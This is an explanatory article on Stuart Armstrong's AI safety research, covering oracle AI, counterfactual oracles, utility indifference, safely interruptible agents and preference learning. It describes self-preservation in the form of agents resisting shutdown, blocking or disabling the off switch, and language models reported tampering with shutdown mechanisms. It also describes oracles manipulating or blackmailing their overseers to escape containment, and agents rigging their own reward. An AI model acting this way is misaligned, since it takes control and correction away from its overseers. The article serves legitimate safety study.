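# Stuart Armstrong's work on AI safety, from the Future of Humanity Institute to Aligned AI

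## Who is Stuart Armstrong, and why does he think advanced AI is dangerous?

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician and philosopher who works on the safety of artificial intelligence (AI). He spent about a decade at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, where he wrote about AI systems that only answer questions, machines that do not resist being switched off, and how to give a machine human values. In February 2022 he and Rebecca Gorman launched a company, Aligned AI.

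The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study large questions about humanity's future, and the university closed it on 16 April 2024. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that FHI spent its early years largely on the ethics of human enhancement. FHI turned to AI after 2009, when Bostrom began a book on existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects). The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI hired Armstrong as a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, while Bostrom was working on the book.

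Armstrong was at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2011, according to the institute's own report. ReligionLink's *Stuart Armstrong*, an entry in a directory for journalists, wrongly says his fellowship there began in 2020. Its end date of 2022 is plausible, given when he launched Aligned AI. Before working on AI safety, he earned an Oxford doctorate in geometry and worked in computational biochemistry, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

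### Alignment, reward and utility

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people intend. An email spam filter shows why this is hard. Its owner wants to block junk and keep everything else. Engineers cannot program that goal directly, so they train the filter with a reward function, a rule that scores its behaviour, for example by giving it one point for each junk message it blocks. A filter that blocks all mail, including a letter from the hospital, earns every point. The engineers can add a penalty for blocking real mail, but then they have to decide how many junk messages one hospital letter is worth.

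A utility function, a concept used more in theory than in training, is a numerical ranking of outcomes that an idealised agent tries to maximise. For example, an agent might rate an inbox with only real mail 10, one with some junk 7, and an empty one 0. Much of the early writing on AI risk reasons about agents of this kind. Burden and colleagues (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, point out that human beings do not obviously behave this way, so human-level intelligence does not require it. Whether very capable machines will behave this way is an important open question.

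### The argument of *Smarter Than Us*

In February 2014, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, released *Smarter Than Us*, a short book it had commissioned from Armstrong for general readers (MIRI, *New eBook*, 2014). Armstrong (2014) starts from the idea that humans steer the future because they are the cleverest species, and that cleverer machines would steer it instead. Six months later, he explained the argument in more detail in *Your essential guide to the rise of the intelligent machines*, published in The Conversation.

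Armstrong begins his argument by comparing humans with chimpanzees. Human brains are not much bigger, yet humans number billions and run industries, while chimpanzees number a few hundred thousand and use simple wooden tools. Human decisions now determine whether many other species survive. Armstrong thinks machines could gain a similar advantage over people. Once a computer reaches human level at a task, it tends to go far beyond that level, as happened with long division and chess. Software can also copy itself, so one expert program can become a thousand experts working at high speed. He thinks such machines could gain power in many ways, including predicting the stock market, hacking, running economies that come to depend on them, or advising everyone personally and so "manipulating the planet one human at a time".

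Armstrong claims that most goals, even dull ones, become dangerous when the system pursuing them is powerful enough, though a powerful system with a good goal would do no harm. A weak spam filter can only delete messages, but a very powerful one could reduce spam further by shutting down the internet or killing everyone who might send it. An AI built to raise happiness, as measured by surveys, could kill the people who report being unhappy.

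People don't have to rule such things out when they give each other orders, because they already understand many of the unstated limits. Armstrong argues that a machine would need those limits spelled out. A complete list would amount to a theory of human value, which philosophers have failed to produce for millennia, and programmers would have to code it without a mistake. He grants that a clever machine might know what its makers meant, but says this would give it no reason to comply: "Its motivation is its programming, not what the programming should have been." As long as people could still switch it off, the machine would best serve its goal by looking harmless. Armstrong doesn't claim that any of this is certain, but he considers it too probable to dismiss.

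### An objection from 2026

Power, resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that power is useful but distinguishes this from the claim that agents will pursue it. The case for catastrophe needs a still stronger claim, that many agents will pursue power so hard that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad compares power to money, which would help with most of a person's aims. Most people still do not rob banks, because they also care about others, fairness and the law.

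Thorstad does not discuss Armstrong's book, but the objection applies to its claim that most goals become dangerous with enough power. The spam filter kills people only if its scoring counts nothing but spam. If the scoring gives any weight to other things, the conclusion no longer follows. The objection does not affect the claim that intelligence brings power.

Thorstad also doubts that anyone will need to spell out human values in code, since language models pick up a great deal of moral understanding from text. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model well short of the best, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This does date the 2014 picture, in which programmers write out a theory of the good life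 line by line. It weakens the rest of the argument less, because Armstrong had already separated knowing what people mean from acting on it, and a chat transcript is mainly evidence of the knowing. But if a dangerous machine would also give reassuring answers, then those answers aren't evidence for either side, and the dispute has to be settled by what systems do when they act.

Some researchers have tried to prove the disputed step mathematically. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied simple environments in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. They showed that if one move keeps more options open than another, it is the better move under at least as many reshufflings of the rewards. An agent can't leave the shutdown state, so most reshufflings favor avoiding it. Thorstad answers that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on reshuffled ones. A person who would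 help an old lady across the road doesn't become likely to rob her just because the street offers many opportunities for crime. This objection seems right as far as it goes, since the theorem gives reason to worry about real systems only with a further premise about which goals training produces. But Thorstad is confident that a capable learner would end up with decent goals, which is also an assumption about training that no theorem supports.

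### Forecasting the arrival of AI

Armstrong's argument does not depend on when advanced AI arrives, and one of his early FHI studies gives reasons to distrust predicted dates. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions going back to 1950, which researchers at MIRI (then the Singularity Institute) had collected. In 95 of them, the forecaster gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

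The predicted dates were scattered, and gaps of fifty years between them were common, but many forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after they were made. This was true of 21 of the 62 forecasts that the paper counted as expert and 13 of the 33 non-expert ones. The 15 forecasts that had already failed showed much the same pattern. The data did not support another popular theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan.

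The comparison between experts and non-experts has since proved invalid. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast rested on expert authority, so Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good were each counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by type and found that the groups differed. Researchers working on general AI put 54 per cent of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers, 47 per cent for futurists and 13 per cent for everyone else. These percentages are based on small numbers. The study still shows that forecasters tend to place AI a couple of decades away, but it doesn't support the idea that experts know no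 more than anyone else.

The paper explains why such forecasting is hard without relying on the spreadsheet. People judge well when they get quick feedback, but forecasters of human-level AI get none. People are also better at predicting steady work than insight. As an example of insight, Armstrong and Sotala asked how anyone could estimate when the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859, would be proved. They guessed from its age that it probably wasn't about to be solved.

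The bunched forecasts look better in 2026 than they did when the paper came out. Fifteen to 25 years from 2012 means 2027 to 2037, and those dates no longer sound like a way of putting the question off. But the method behind them is no better, because people who say "in about twenty years" in every decade will eventually be right. Armstrong's own forecast from that period was very wide. He told an interviewer that AI was likely in five to 80 years, and gave a 90 per cent chance of it arriving within two centuries.

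### Racing to the precipice

The other study, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), models how careful the builders of AI will be. In its game, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

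The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that figure exceeds 1. Safety therefore falls with more teams or more enmity. It rises with a larger µ, because the race then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

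The authors did not expect that giving the teams more information would raise the risk. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the paper's formulas give no risk of disaster when the teams know nothing, a risk of one in three when each knows only its own capability, and five in twelve when each knows both teams' capabilities. In that last case, the leading team can be only as safe as its lead allows, so it takes more risk when the second team is close behind.

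In this model, ignorance is never more dangerous than knowledge, but the order of private and public knowledge can reverse, with public knowledge safer when enmity is low and skill matters little. Adding teams usually raises the risk. In the example above, going from two teams to five under ignorance raises it from zero to 60 per cent. But when each team knows only its own strength and skill matters a great deal, extra teams make the race safer, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

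*Racing to the Precipice* recommends building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Its conclusions depend on its assumptions, which include a single winner and a fixed trade-off between safety and speed, and the paper does not test the model against any real race. In a footnote, the 2013 paper describes AI researchers as close to the model's no-information case, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. If so, the model implies that the danger grows as it becomes clearer who is ahead.

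### From extinction to manipulation

Armstrong has usually paired his warnings with hope. Danaylov (2014), in *Stuart Armstrong*, titled their interview "The future is going to be wonderful", on condition that existential risks do not get us first. An undated talk notice, TEDxUNIC's *Existential risks and extreme opportunities*, describes AI risk as "the least understood, but potentially the deadliest of all" and promises abundance if people can solve the problem. According to an OxTalks notice, he also spoke at Oxford about misuse of AI by bad actors and about AI as a strategic asset that states would compete for and attack.

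His later work includes more immediate harms. In 2014 he described manipulation as one way a superintelligence might gain power. By March 2023 he, Matija Franklin, Rebecca Gorman and Hal Ashton were treating it as a matter for legislators. Their article on the OECD's AI site, *The EU's AI Act needs to address critical manipulation methods* (2023), is about algorithms that "hack" people's preferences and change the person. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, was still in draft at the time.

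This is the same kind of alignment problem as the spam filter. If a reward function counts how often users get what they prefer, a system can score equally well by satisfying their preferences or by shifting them towards something easier to satisfy. Armstrong also co-wrote a 2022 call for multidisciplinary research on preference change. *AI Chaperones Are (Really) All You Need to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (August 2025), the latest of his papers in the CSAuthors bibliography, concerns parasocial relationships, the one-sided attachments that people form with chatbots.

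## Can an AI be limited to answering questions, or made not to resist shutdown?

An oracle AI, which only answers questions, could use almost none of the routes to power that *Smarter Than Us* describes. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked whether this limit would make it safe.

An AI with a flawed goal should do less damage if a person has to read each answer and decide how to act on it. Making an unrestricted superintelligence safe had proved considerably harder than expected, so a narrower design seemed worth examining. The paper discusses several ways to control the machine, such as isolating it, limiting what it can say and shaping its motives, and finds problems with them.

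The main difficulty is that answers also affect the world. An oracle with a reason to seek more freedom could try to win over, bribe or blackmail the people who question it, or give advice whose side effects would eventually lead to its release. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal experiments in which a person playing the oracle persuaded another person, playing its supervisor, to let it out surprisingly often. Role-playing is weak evidence about machines, but it suggests that people are less reliable at keeping an oracle contained than they expect to be. The 2012 paper concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

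### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried to remove the oracle's incentive to manipulate people. They assumed a worst case in which at least one possible answer would get the oracle released, the oracle could find that answer, and release would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would then always give that answer. Switching the oracle off before anyone reads its answer would remove this incentive, but also any incentive to answer well.

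Their counterfactual oracle avoids this problem by leaving it to chance whether anyone reads its answer. Usually, people read the answer, but only after the oracle has shut down with a reward of zero. Occasionally, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system rewards the oracle for the answer's accuracy once the outcome is known. Because the oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, it gains nothing by influencing its readers.

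The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity people ask about, o is the oracle's answer, and I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, which means a forecaster gets the best average score by giving its true expectation. One such rule is −(F − o)², the negative squared error. The oracle's best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the expected value of F if nobody reads the forecast.

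Predicting a bank failure shows the difference this makes. Suppose a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing this year. Publishing a forecast of 5 per cent would not change that, but publishing a forecast of 99 per cent would start a run on the bank and make failure 99 per cent likely. If failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, an ordinary oracle has an expected squared error of 0.0475 when it publishes 5 per cent and 0.0099 when it publishes 99 per cent. It therefore scores better by causing the run, because the outcome is then easier to predict.

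A counterfactual oracle is scored only on forecasts that are erased before anyone reads them, and a forecast that nobody sees can't start a bank run. Its best answer is therefore 5 per cent, whereas answering 99 per cent would give it an expected error of 0.93. If the bank were in real trouble and the oracle answered 60 per cent, the regulator could arrange a rescue. The forecast might then look wrong, but that would be a good result. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

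Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70 per cent of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from rounds in which its forecast was erased, and its error in those rounds fell to zero, but its published forecasts were still wrong. If a company would have made 6 and the oracle forecast 6, the company actually made 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts would forecast 10.5 for the same company, because only that forecast would match the resulting profit.

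This error is built into the design. A counterfactual oracle can't predict what will happen once people have read its answer, which is often what they want to know. The regulator learns how the bank would do if the oracle gave no answer, and has to work out separately how an announcement or a rescue would change that.

An automatic system must also be able to score answers to the question. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. People also can't get round an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this, and its forecast would then allow for people reading the second oracle's answer. So the regulator would occasionally have to do without the warning, even if the bank was about to fail.

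It is also unclear whether training would produce an oracle of this kind. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* discusses how training might instead produce one that predicts what will happen when people read its answer. If training used only erasures, both oracles would make the same predictions, because nobody reads the answer after an erasure. Their predictions would differ only once people were relying on them.

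The 2017 paper also describes a low-bandwidth oracle, which has to choose from a short list of answers that people consider safe. People always read its answer, so it can help with some decisions that a counterfactual oracle handles awkwardly. To choose between research projects, for example, they could fund the oracle's pick and another project chosen at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its pick turned out. But a short list doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers, since a "yes" when asked whether a bank will fail could start a run. Combining oracles is also risky, because if two oracles each supply half of the answer to a question with 1,024 possible answers, they could jointly produce a dangerous message that neither could send alone.

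In 2019 Armstrong offered $1,000 in prizes for good questions to ask these oracles. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle had it speed up difficult human work by predicting what people would produce if they did it themselves. This could save a lot of time, although people would still have to do the work after each erasure so that the system could score the prediction.

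### Utility indifference

An AI that acts in the world needs other safeguards, and an obvious one is an off switch. But an agent can usually achieve more of its goal by staying on, which gives it an incentive to resist shutdown. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Armstrong studied how to remove this incentive. They call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction or shutdown and does not manipulate the people in charge. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and make sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

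The paper rejects two simple solutions. Adding a penalty for deception would give the agent a reason to look for deceptions the penalty didn't cover. Making the agent uncertain about its goal would not be enough either. An agent whose goal was to make people feel satisfied might want to learn which drugs worked best, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people.

Giving the agent a fixed score for shutting down doesn't work well either. Suppose it gets 10 points for carrying on and 0 for stopping, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. If it leaves the button alone, it can expect 5 points. If it can block the button and loses 1 point by doing so, it is sure of 9, so it will block the button. If the score for stopping is raised to 20, the agent gains when someone presses the button, and it might do harm on purpose to make that happen.

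Utility indifference, a technique that Armstrong developed, adjusts the score so that the agent expects the same amount either way:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + θ if someone presses it

θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

U_N is the utility function for the agent's normal task, U_S is one that rewards shutting down, and E is expected value. The correction θ is a function of the agent's first action, which the agent takes before anyone decides whether to press the button.

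If carrying on is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0, θ is 10 − 0 = 10. Adding θ makes stopping worth 0 + 10, the same as carrying on. Blocking the button still lowers the agent's total by 1, to 9, so the agent has no reason to block it. It also has no reason to give up any utility to get someone to press it. Once someone does press it, no later action can change θ, so the agent does whatever U_S ranks highest, which is to shut down.

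Soares and colleagues proved that their version of the method has these properties, but showed that it still fails because it gives the agent no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the agent is writing software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machines respond to the button takes a little extra effort, which lowers U_N from 10 to 9.9. If the machines keep running after a shutdown, U_S is −1,000, but θ rises to 1,010, so the agent's total is still 10. The agent leaves the safety feature out because including it would give a total of only 9.9. The correction fully offsets any loss in U_S, however large. Soares and colleagues note that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids this failure, but agents using it still act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

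The agent can also have a reason to press the button itself. Before it learns whether anyone will press the button, it acts as if nobody will. In the paper's example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press, E[U_N | not pressed], is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as though doing so could make the coin land heads. An agent that couldn't reach its button might plan to do something destructive after any bad result, so that people would shut it down.

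The authors thought that a different way of reasoning about "what if nobody presses the button" might fix the coin problem. They expected the machinery problem to be harder, because the method depends on compensating the agent for a shutdown. Even U_S is hard to write. If the agent is halfway through building a tower, stopping every machine at once could endanger people nearby, while taking the structure down safely could mean keeping parts of the agent running for days.

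The paper therefore leaves the problem unsolved, but it shows that an agent must do more than not resist shutdown. An agent that is indifferent to whether it can be shut down will neglect the off switch to save even a little effort.

### Safely interruptible agents

The 2015 paper gave its agent a utility function and worked out what the agent would do. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau, of Google DeepMind, and Armstrong instead studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from experience which actions bring reward. MIRI's *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016) called this "a new angle of attack" on corrigibility.

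Their example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot gets nothing for those trips, so its average reward per trip falls from 1 to 0.5. It learns to stay indoors, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. In other cases, an agent might learn to disable the button.

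Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. When someone presses the button, the agent follows a different policy, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff. The agent is safely interruptible if it still learns to behave as it should in a world where nobody will interrupt it again.

The formal definition compares the policy the agent has learned with the best possible policy without interruptions, in the situations the agent actually reaches, including those it reaches because of interruptions. The strong version requires the difference between their expected future rewards to shrink to zero, while the weak version requires this only of the average difference over time. Pressing the button can't always work at first, because a robot that people stopped on every trip would never learn what fetching a box was worth.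 The definition therefore lets the chance that a press takes effect start lower and rise towards certainty.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already meets the definition. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The "max" means that the algorithm uses the value of the best action available next, whatever the agent actually does. A similar algorithm, Sarsa, uses r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent really takes next, even if an interruption forced it.

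Suppose the robot has just gone outside, where carrying a box is worth 1 and a forced shutdown is worth 0. Ignoring the discount, Q-learning assigns going outside a value of 1. Sarsa averages the successful trips with the interrupted ones and gets 0.5, less than the 0.6 for sorting. To fix this, Orseau and Armstrong changed Sarsa so that, after an interruption, it updates its estimate with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. They proved that this version is safely interruptible.

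These proofs assume that the number of situations is finite, that the agent can reach each situation from any other, and that it keeps trying every action. The paper also proves a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No real computer could run this agent, but it is a counterexample to the idea that a sufficiently intelligent learner must resist being switched off.

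The result assumes that the designers have already chosen the right reward function, so it doesn't help with an agent that has learned the wrong goal. The robot also never learns to avoid the rain, so someone has to keep carrying it back in. Orseau and Armstrong did not know whether the result could extend to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of learning the value of each action. This is a significant gap today because developers mostly use these methods when they train language models by reinforcement learning.

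### Shutdown and corrigibility in language models

*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests in which some AI models resisted shutdown by tampering with a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish a task. It uses the 2015 paper to define the problem, but studies how models behave rather than designing a utility function for them. It adds shutdown requests at different points in existing tasks, so researchers can keep using the method with harder tasks as models improve.

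*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025), one of several recent proposals close to Armstrong's approach, describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. The AI predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could prevent changes to its goal without losing any reward. It then chooses the action with the highest prediction, without planning for later rewards. Since the predictions already assume that the AI can block changes, it gains nothing by actually blocking them. This resembles the indifferent agent of 2015, which acted as if nobody would press its button. Hudson reports corrigible behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models that were given the goal in a prompt. The language-model result is limited evidence, because following instructions to be corrigible is easier than staying corrigible after training on some other goal.

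Other researchers have changed the problem. The 2015 paper said an agent should have no incentive to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops this condition, because an agent that is about to cause a catastrophe arguably should encourage people to stop it. That argument seems reasonable, but it doesn't justify what the agent does in the coin example, where it uses the button to escape bad luck.

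Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, cite the 2015 paper as a foundation but abandon indifference. They propose training a language model with a single goal, which is to help a particular person or group, its "principal", to understand, correct and control it. Such a model would have a reason to repair a broken off switch, which the indifferent agent lacked. It would obey a shutdown command without compensation, because obeying would be part of its goal. Potham and Harms also suggest that corrigibility might reinforce itself, because a model with this goal would help people fix its remaining flaws. They describe ways to train and test such models but report no results, so their work does not yet show whether training would produce this goal or a model that only appeared to have it.

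Even if the training worked, much would depend on the principal. In one of the paper's examples, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the model refuses. Potham and Harms count the refusal as a failure of corrigibility, because the model is pursuing something other than keeping its principal in control. They also want technical limits to block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. Those limits would have to come from outside the model's goal, since the goal of serving its principal would give it no reason to respect them.

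## Can a machine learn what people value by watching them?

Even an agent that accepts correction needs a goal, and Armstrong had argued in *Smarter Than Us* that programmers could not realistically write out human values in code. A machine could instead infer what people want from what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. Most such methods assume that people act rationally apart from random slips, but many human mistakes are systematic. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what a machine could learn about a person's wants if it didn't already know how rational the person was.

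They treat behaviour as the joint product of a reward function R, which scores actions by how much the person wants them, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions, mistakes included. In symbols, p(R) = π, where the policy π is what the person would do in every situation. The machine can observe π but has to work out p and R.

### A dieter and a cake

Suppose a dieter eats salad for lunch every day and a slice of cake at nine every evening. Most people would say that he wants to lose weight and that his willpower fails when he is tired. Armstrong and Mindermann describe three degenerate explanations, so called because they fit any behaviour at all. Applied to the dieter, they look like this:

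| Explanation | How he chooses | Score for eating cake at nine | Score for going without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | Takes the highest-scoring action | 1 | 0 |
| Perfectly anti-rational | Takes the lowest-scoring action | −1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | Eats the cake whatever the scores are | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a machine watches a man choose both cake and salad. If it assumed he was perfectly rational, it would keep his fridge stocked with cake. If it assumed he was anti-rational, it would take away both the cake and the salad, because it would conclude that he hated everything he chose. If it assumed he was indifferent, it would have no reason to do anything for him.

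Watching him for longer would not help, because all three explanations predict his behaviour perfectly. The paper even assumes that the machine already knows what he would do in every situation. Asking him would not help either, because his answer is more behaviour, which each explanation accounts for just as it does the cake.

Without some assumption about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. The possible harm is large because, whatever the machine does, under some reward function it falls short of the best possible result by at least half as much as the worst possible mistake would.

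### Why the simplest explanation does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. This rule does not eliminate the degenerate explanations, even though they look contrived, because each is hardly longer than a description of the behaviour itself.

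To see why, take any planner and reward function that fit the dieter. Applying the planner to the reward function gives his behaviour, so a program for the pair needs only a short addition to become a program for the behaviour. A few more lines then produce a degenerate explanation, such as "score 1 for whatever this program does and 0 for anything else". Suppose the simplest pair takes 1,000,000 bits and each of these two additions takes 100. The degenerate explanation then takes at most 1,000,200 bits, so no other pair can be more than 200 bits shorter than it.

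The true explanation is probably much longer, because it has to include the dieter's real values and the exact pattern of his mistakes. In the bias called anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. A full account would have to give the size of this effect in every case and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and the same person may answer differently when the questions come in another order. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation needs information that the behaviour doesn't contain. They prove that simplicity can't rule out the degenerate explanations, but the stronger claim, that simplicity favours them over the true one, depends on the conjecture.

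A machine that favors simple explanations also can't tell a person's wants from their exact opposites. If it reverses every score in the true explanation and also reverses the planner, the two changes cancel out and the predicted behavior stays the same. In the reversed explanation, the dieter eats salad because he wants to gain weight and plans badly. This explanation is almost as simple as the true one, since its program is longer by little more than two minus signs.

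A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single character. The result therefore applies only to languages that can express basic operations, such as reversing a score, in short programs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

### The assumptions a machine needs

People may still have values, and machines may still be able to learn them. People constantly judge what others want and where they have gone wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share normative assumptions, or assumptions about what counts as a value and what counts as a mistake. One might be that what the dieter wants when calm matters more than what he does when tired. No record of his meals could establish that. They treat this as a case of David Hume's argument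 that facts about what is can't by themselves show what ought to be.

The result also covers only behaviour, and an appendix explains how evidence from inside a person's head might help. In its example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand can beat, but Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because of the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems confident. Her call fits both of these opposite goals. An observer who could read the procedure in her head, and knew what each part of it stood for, could tell whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner.

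Other researchers hoped that a machine could learn people's biases from data instead of someone specifying them. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, accepted the impossibility result and looked for the weakest assumptions that would avoid it. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either some tasks where the person's goal was already known or an assumption that the person was close to rational.

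They tested this on simulated agents with built-in biases, such as short-sightedness and overconfidence, moving around small grids. They measured how much of the available reward a machine could collect by pursuing the goals it had inferred. It averaged 90 per cent when it knew the goals in some tasks and 86 per cent when it started by assuming the agents were nearly rational. Without learning the biases, it averaged 80 per cent if it assumed the agents made random slips and 67 per cent if it assumed they were perfectly rational. Learning the biases helped, but the neural network used to learn them planned imprecisely. When the agent was perfectly rational, exact planning collected 98 per cent of the reward and the network about 87.

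The most revealing test dropped the assumption that the agent was nearly rational. For the perfectly rational agent, the reward collected fell from 88.5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, but the machine's accuracy in predicting the agent's moves in new grids rose from 64 to 72 per cent. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument would suggest, the machine had learned to predict the agent's behaviour but had learned almost nothing about the agent's goals.

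### When the learner can steer the lesson

An assistant that worked with someone for years would have to act while still learning what they wanted, so its actions could affect what it learned. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues illustrate this in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) with a child choosing between banking and medicine. The child will follow the career advice of the first parent they ask. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1.

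If the child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing whom to ask, so it learns nothing from the answer. The paper calls such a process riggable. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the probability-weighted average of the reward functions it might end up with. It is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change. This would be the case if the parents agreed and the child didn't know which career they favoured.

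Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is meant to want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can reverse the rule so that it is rewarded for losing. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the rule.

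A riggable learning process can make an agent act against every goal it might have. If the child loses 1 point by asking its mother, whichever career it ends up with, then asking its father is better for both a future banker and a future doctor. The child still asks its mother, because her answer leads to banking and 10 − 1 = 9 points, while its father's leads to medicine and only 1 point.

An agent may also avoid learning. In one experiment, a simulated robot could collect money, worth 10 to a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. Either parent would say "doctor" if asked, and the robot's model of the world included this. But until it asked, its reward function stayed an even mixture of the two careers. It went straight for the money, which it valued at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. Under the correct reward function, it earned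 −0.1.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy like the counterfactual oracle. An agent told to pursue whatever goal people put in an envelope an hour from now could write the goal itself. If people instead told it to pursue the goal they would have written had they never switched it on, it would gain nothing by tampering with the envelope. But somebody still has to define such a goal precisely, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This is awkward for corrigibility, which makes a system safer by letting people correct it while it runs.

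### Research Agenda v0.9

Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9" (2019) proposes a way to supply the missing assumptions. He explained it in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Since behaviour isn't enough, he looks for preferences in the mental models people use when they imagine how things might turn out. Someone planning a trip to the cinema may picture going alone or with a friend, and prefer going with the friend. Armstrong calls this a partial preference because it compares two situations and ignores nearly everything else. Treating these comparisons as a person's real preferences is itself a normative assumption, which he adopts openly.

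The AI would collect many partial preferences, partly by asking short hypothetical questions that are unlikely to change the person's mind. It would extend each preference to a wider range of situations, weight it by its strength, and combine them into one utility function. Preferences about the world would mostly be added together. Preferences about what sort of person to be seem more fragile, so the AI would combine them in a way that avoids sacrificing any one of them. People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. If the dieter wishes he didn't crave cake, that wish would reduce the weight of the craving.

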